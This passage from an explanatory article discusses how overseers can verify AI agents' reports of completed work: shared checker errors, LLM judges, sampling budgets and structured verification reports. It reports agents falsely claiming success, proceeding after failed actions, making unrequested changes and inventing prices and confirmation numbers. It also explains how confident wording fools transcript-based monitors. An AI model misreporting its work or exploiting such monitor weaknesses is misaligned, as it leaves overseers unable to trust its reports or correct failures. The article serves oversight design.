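| Stale or partial read | remains | remains if it reads the same copy | removed if the new path is current and complete |
| Wrong condition | remains | may be noticed if the model works from the original request | remains unless the new path tests the effect itself |
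| Misread result | removed if ordinary code makes the comparison | less likely, but possible | remains |
| False report | removed if the result goes straight to the overseer | removed for the first agent, but the second may report falsely | remains |

If the harness runs a query and the model reports the answer, the model can still misread or misreport it. To rule out both errors, the harness has to compare the result with the expected value and send the outcome directly to the overseer. But the harness can't ensure that the test checks the right condition. If the agent writes a test that checks only whether a booking exists, the test will pass even if the booking's details are wrong.

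A second model helps most when it can read the records. Many monitoring systems instead show a model the transcript and ask whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges of this kind on tau2-bench, with several versions of the instructions. The best combination of judge and instructions rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't improve on that.

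The judges tended to accept confident language as evidence of completion. If reviewers had inspected only the 10% of runs that the best judge rated most suspicious, they would have found 13% of the false successes, hardly more than by picking runs at random. A simple classifier based on word frequencies would have led them to 72%, although half of the runs it flagged would have been false alarms. The classifier can help reviewers decide which runs to inspect, but like the judges, it reads only text. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20–25% of the classifier's and judges' verdicts changed.

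This shows that a second model has little evidence to go on if it sees only what the first one wrote, not that models are poor at checking records they can query themselves. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested had a related weakness when tools returned partial results.

### Two checkers with the same error

Suppose two agents check the same changes, and each wrongly reports a pass on 30% of uncompleted tasks. If their errors are independent, both report a pass on 9% of those tasks. If both read the same lagging replica, the second may repeat every mistake the first makes, which would keep the share that both pass at 30%.

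Most cases probably fall in between. Suppose that a replica they share misleads both agents on 20% of the uncompleted tasks. On the rest, each makes its own independent mistakes, which bring its total false-pass rate to 30%. Both then report a pass on 21% of the uncompleted tasks. With 80% of the tasks done, the overseer's confidence after two passes is:

| How the second checker's errors relate to the first's | Both pass although the work isn't done | Confidence after two passes |
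|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 30% | 93% |
| Partly shared | 21% | 94% |
| Independent | 9% | 98% |

In the partly shared case, adding more agents can't bring the false-pass rate below 20% if they all read the same replica. One agent with a strongly consistent read would remove that part of the error. Two copies of the same model may also share a mistaken idea of what the task requires, even if they read different replicas.

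Independence also depends on where the checker gets its instructions. If the first agent has picked the wrong project and tells the second to "confirm that project 12 has no public files", the second may check that project without noticing the mistake. The second agent should instead get the user's original request and work out for itself which project to examine.

### What self-checks are good for

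An agent's own check takes little extra work, because the agent already has the connection, the permissions and the details of the change. The agent can also act on the result immediately. If it finds a folder missing, it can stop before moving files into it, while an overseer checking an hour later can only deal with the damage.

Plain failures appear to be common. Microsoft assigned each failed ThinkingBox run to one main category. On average, 79.9% went into a category for agents that hit a tool error, an unmet precondition or an empty lookup and didn't recover. Some of these agents carried on as if the action had worked. The share may overstate the role of such errors, because this category took priority when a run had several faults. Still, these agents had evidence of a problem, and a simple check could have drawn attention to it.

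Agents notice some of their own failures. In Advani's study, 753 of the 1,730 failed runs ended with the agent admitting a problem, handing the customer to a person or asking whether to proceed. Checking a plan before the agent acts on it can also help. When Rezaeian and colleagues had a model check GPT-5.4's plan for missing tools, invalid details and unmet preconditions, the share of runs in which every call was valid rose from 47% to 94% on the same 200 tasks.

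A self-check can improve the work even if it is weak evidence for the overseer. In the example with 1,000 tasks and a 30% false-pass rate, the agent notices 140 of its 200 failures. If it repairs 100 of those, completed tasks rise from 800 to 900. The 60 false passes remain, and the overseer can't distinguish them from correct passes.

Those 60 are also the failures the agent is least able to find. The model that misunderstood the request usually chooses the condition to check, and if a change went to the wrong database because the address was wrong, the read-back uses the same address and checks the same wrong database. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, as the high rate of false success in Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview suggests.

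A self-check may look only at the record the agent meant to change, so it can miss other changes. In 43.30% of ThinkingBox's failed runs, the agent made a change that nobody had asked for. ThinkingBox can find such changes because it has the expected state of the whole database and nobody else is using that database. In a live system, the harness can log every write the agent makes, and the overseer can compare the log with the request.

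### How much independent checking to pay for

Partnership on AI argues that the need to detect an agent's failures in real time depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they can be reversed and what the agent is able to do. Calculating the expected loss from false passes can help an overseer set a budget for checks. Suppose an undetected failure costs £50 on average to put right. If 7.3% of reported passes are false, as in the first example, the expected loss is about £3.70 per pass, and an independent check that finds almost every false pass is worth nearly that much. With a false-pass rate of 2%, only about 0.5% of passes are false, and the same check is worth about 26p.

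Average harm is a poor guide to whether a check is worthwhile when a few failures would be catastrophic. Before an agent deletes data that could be recovered only from a backup, an independent check that the backup exists may be worthwhile even if the agent is almost always right.

The agents' reports can't show the overseer how many passes are false. The overseer can measure this directly by picking reported passes at random and checking them against current records through another data path. To be 95% confident that no more than 7% of passes are false, the overseer needs a sample of just over 40, all of them correct. A limit of 0.5% requires about 600. The sample should come from the kind of work the overseer will rely on, since retail and telecom tasks had very different rates in Advani's study.

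### What a report should contain

An overseer can do little with "I verified the change". A useful report carries enough information for someone else to judge the conclusion or repeat the check. For the customer whose status an agent has set to "active", it might look like this:

```
claim         customer 4182 was active at the time of the read
write         status = active, change ID 7f3a; success reply at 10:42:06.951
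condition     status is "active" and change ID is 7f3a → true
raw response  {"id": 4182, "status": "active", "change_id": "7f3a", "version": 8}
source        crm-production, primary server
read time     10:42:07.310 to 10:42:07.352 UTC
version       8 (7 before the write)
guarantee     linearizable read
checked by    harness
not checked   whether the customer received a welcome message
```

The overseer can use the raw response to detect a result the agent misread, because a program can test the condition again without asking the agent. If the response is long or contains personal data, the report can link to a protected copy.

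The source shows which database and replica answered. It may reveal that the agent was working on a test system, or that two checks which seemed independent used the same replica. The harness should get the name from the connection or the database itself, because a model may supply the name of the database it intended to use.

The times show the order of events. In the example, the read began after the success reply, so if the system was linearizable, the read had to reflect the write. The overseer can also use the times to see how old the evidence is when deciding whether to act on it.

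The version number ties the report to one state of the record. If the overseer later finds version 11 with the status "inactive", the report may still have been true, because somebody could have changed the record since. If the database keeps old versions, the overseer can check what version 8 contained.

The read's consistency guarantee determines which other sequences of events could have produced the same response. If the response had come from an eventually consistent replica, somebody could already have changed the status again before the read. If the guarantee isn't known, the harness should record it as "unknown" so that nobody assumes a strong one.

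The harness should fill in these fields, just as it should keep the version tokens for conditional writes, because a model can produce a detailed record of a check that never took place. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, Mistral-Large-3 invented prices and confirmation numbers. The harness also has to store the report where the agent can't edit it. The model can still add an explanation, but the overseer should be able to tell it apart from the recorded facts.

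The line listing what nobody checked matters most when the task has several parts. In the example, a manager can rely on the report for whether the customer was active at the moment of the read. The manager can also see that nobody has checked whether the customer was welcomed, and can look in the mail system's log before asking the agent to send anything.
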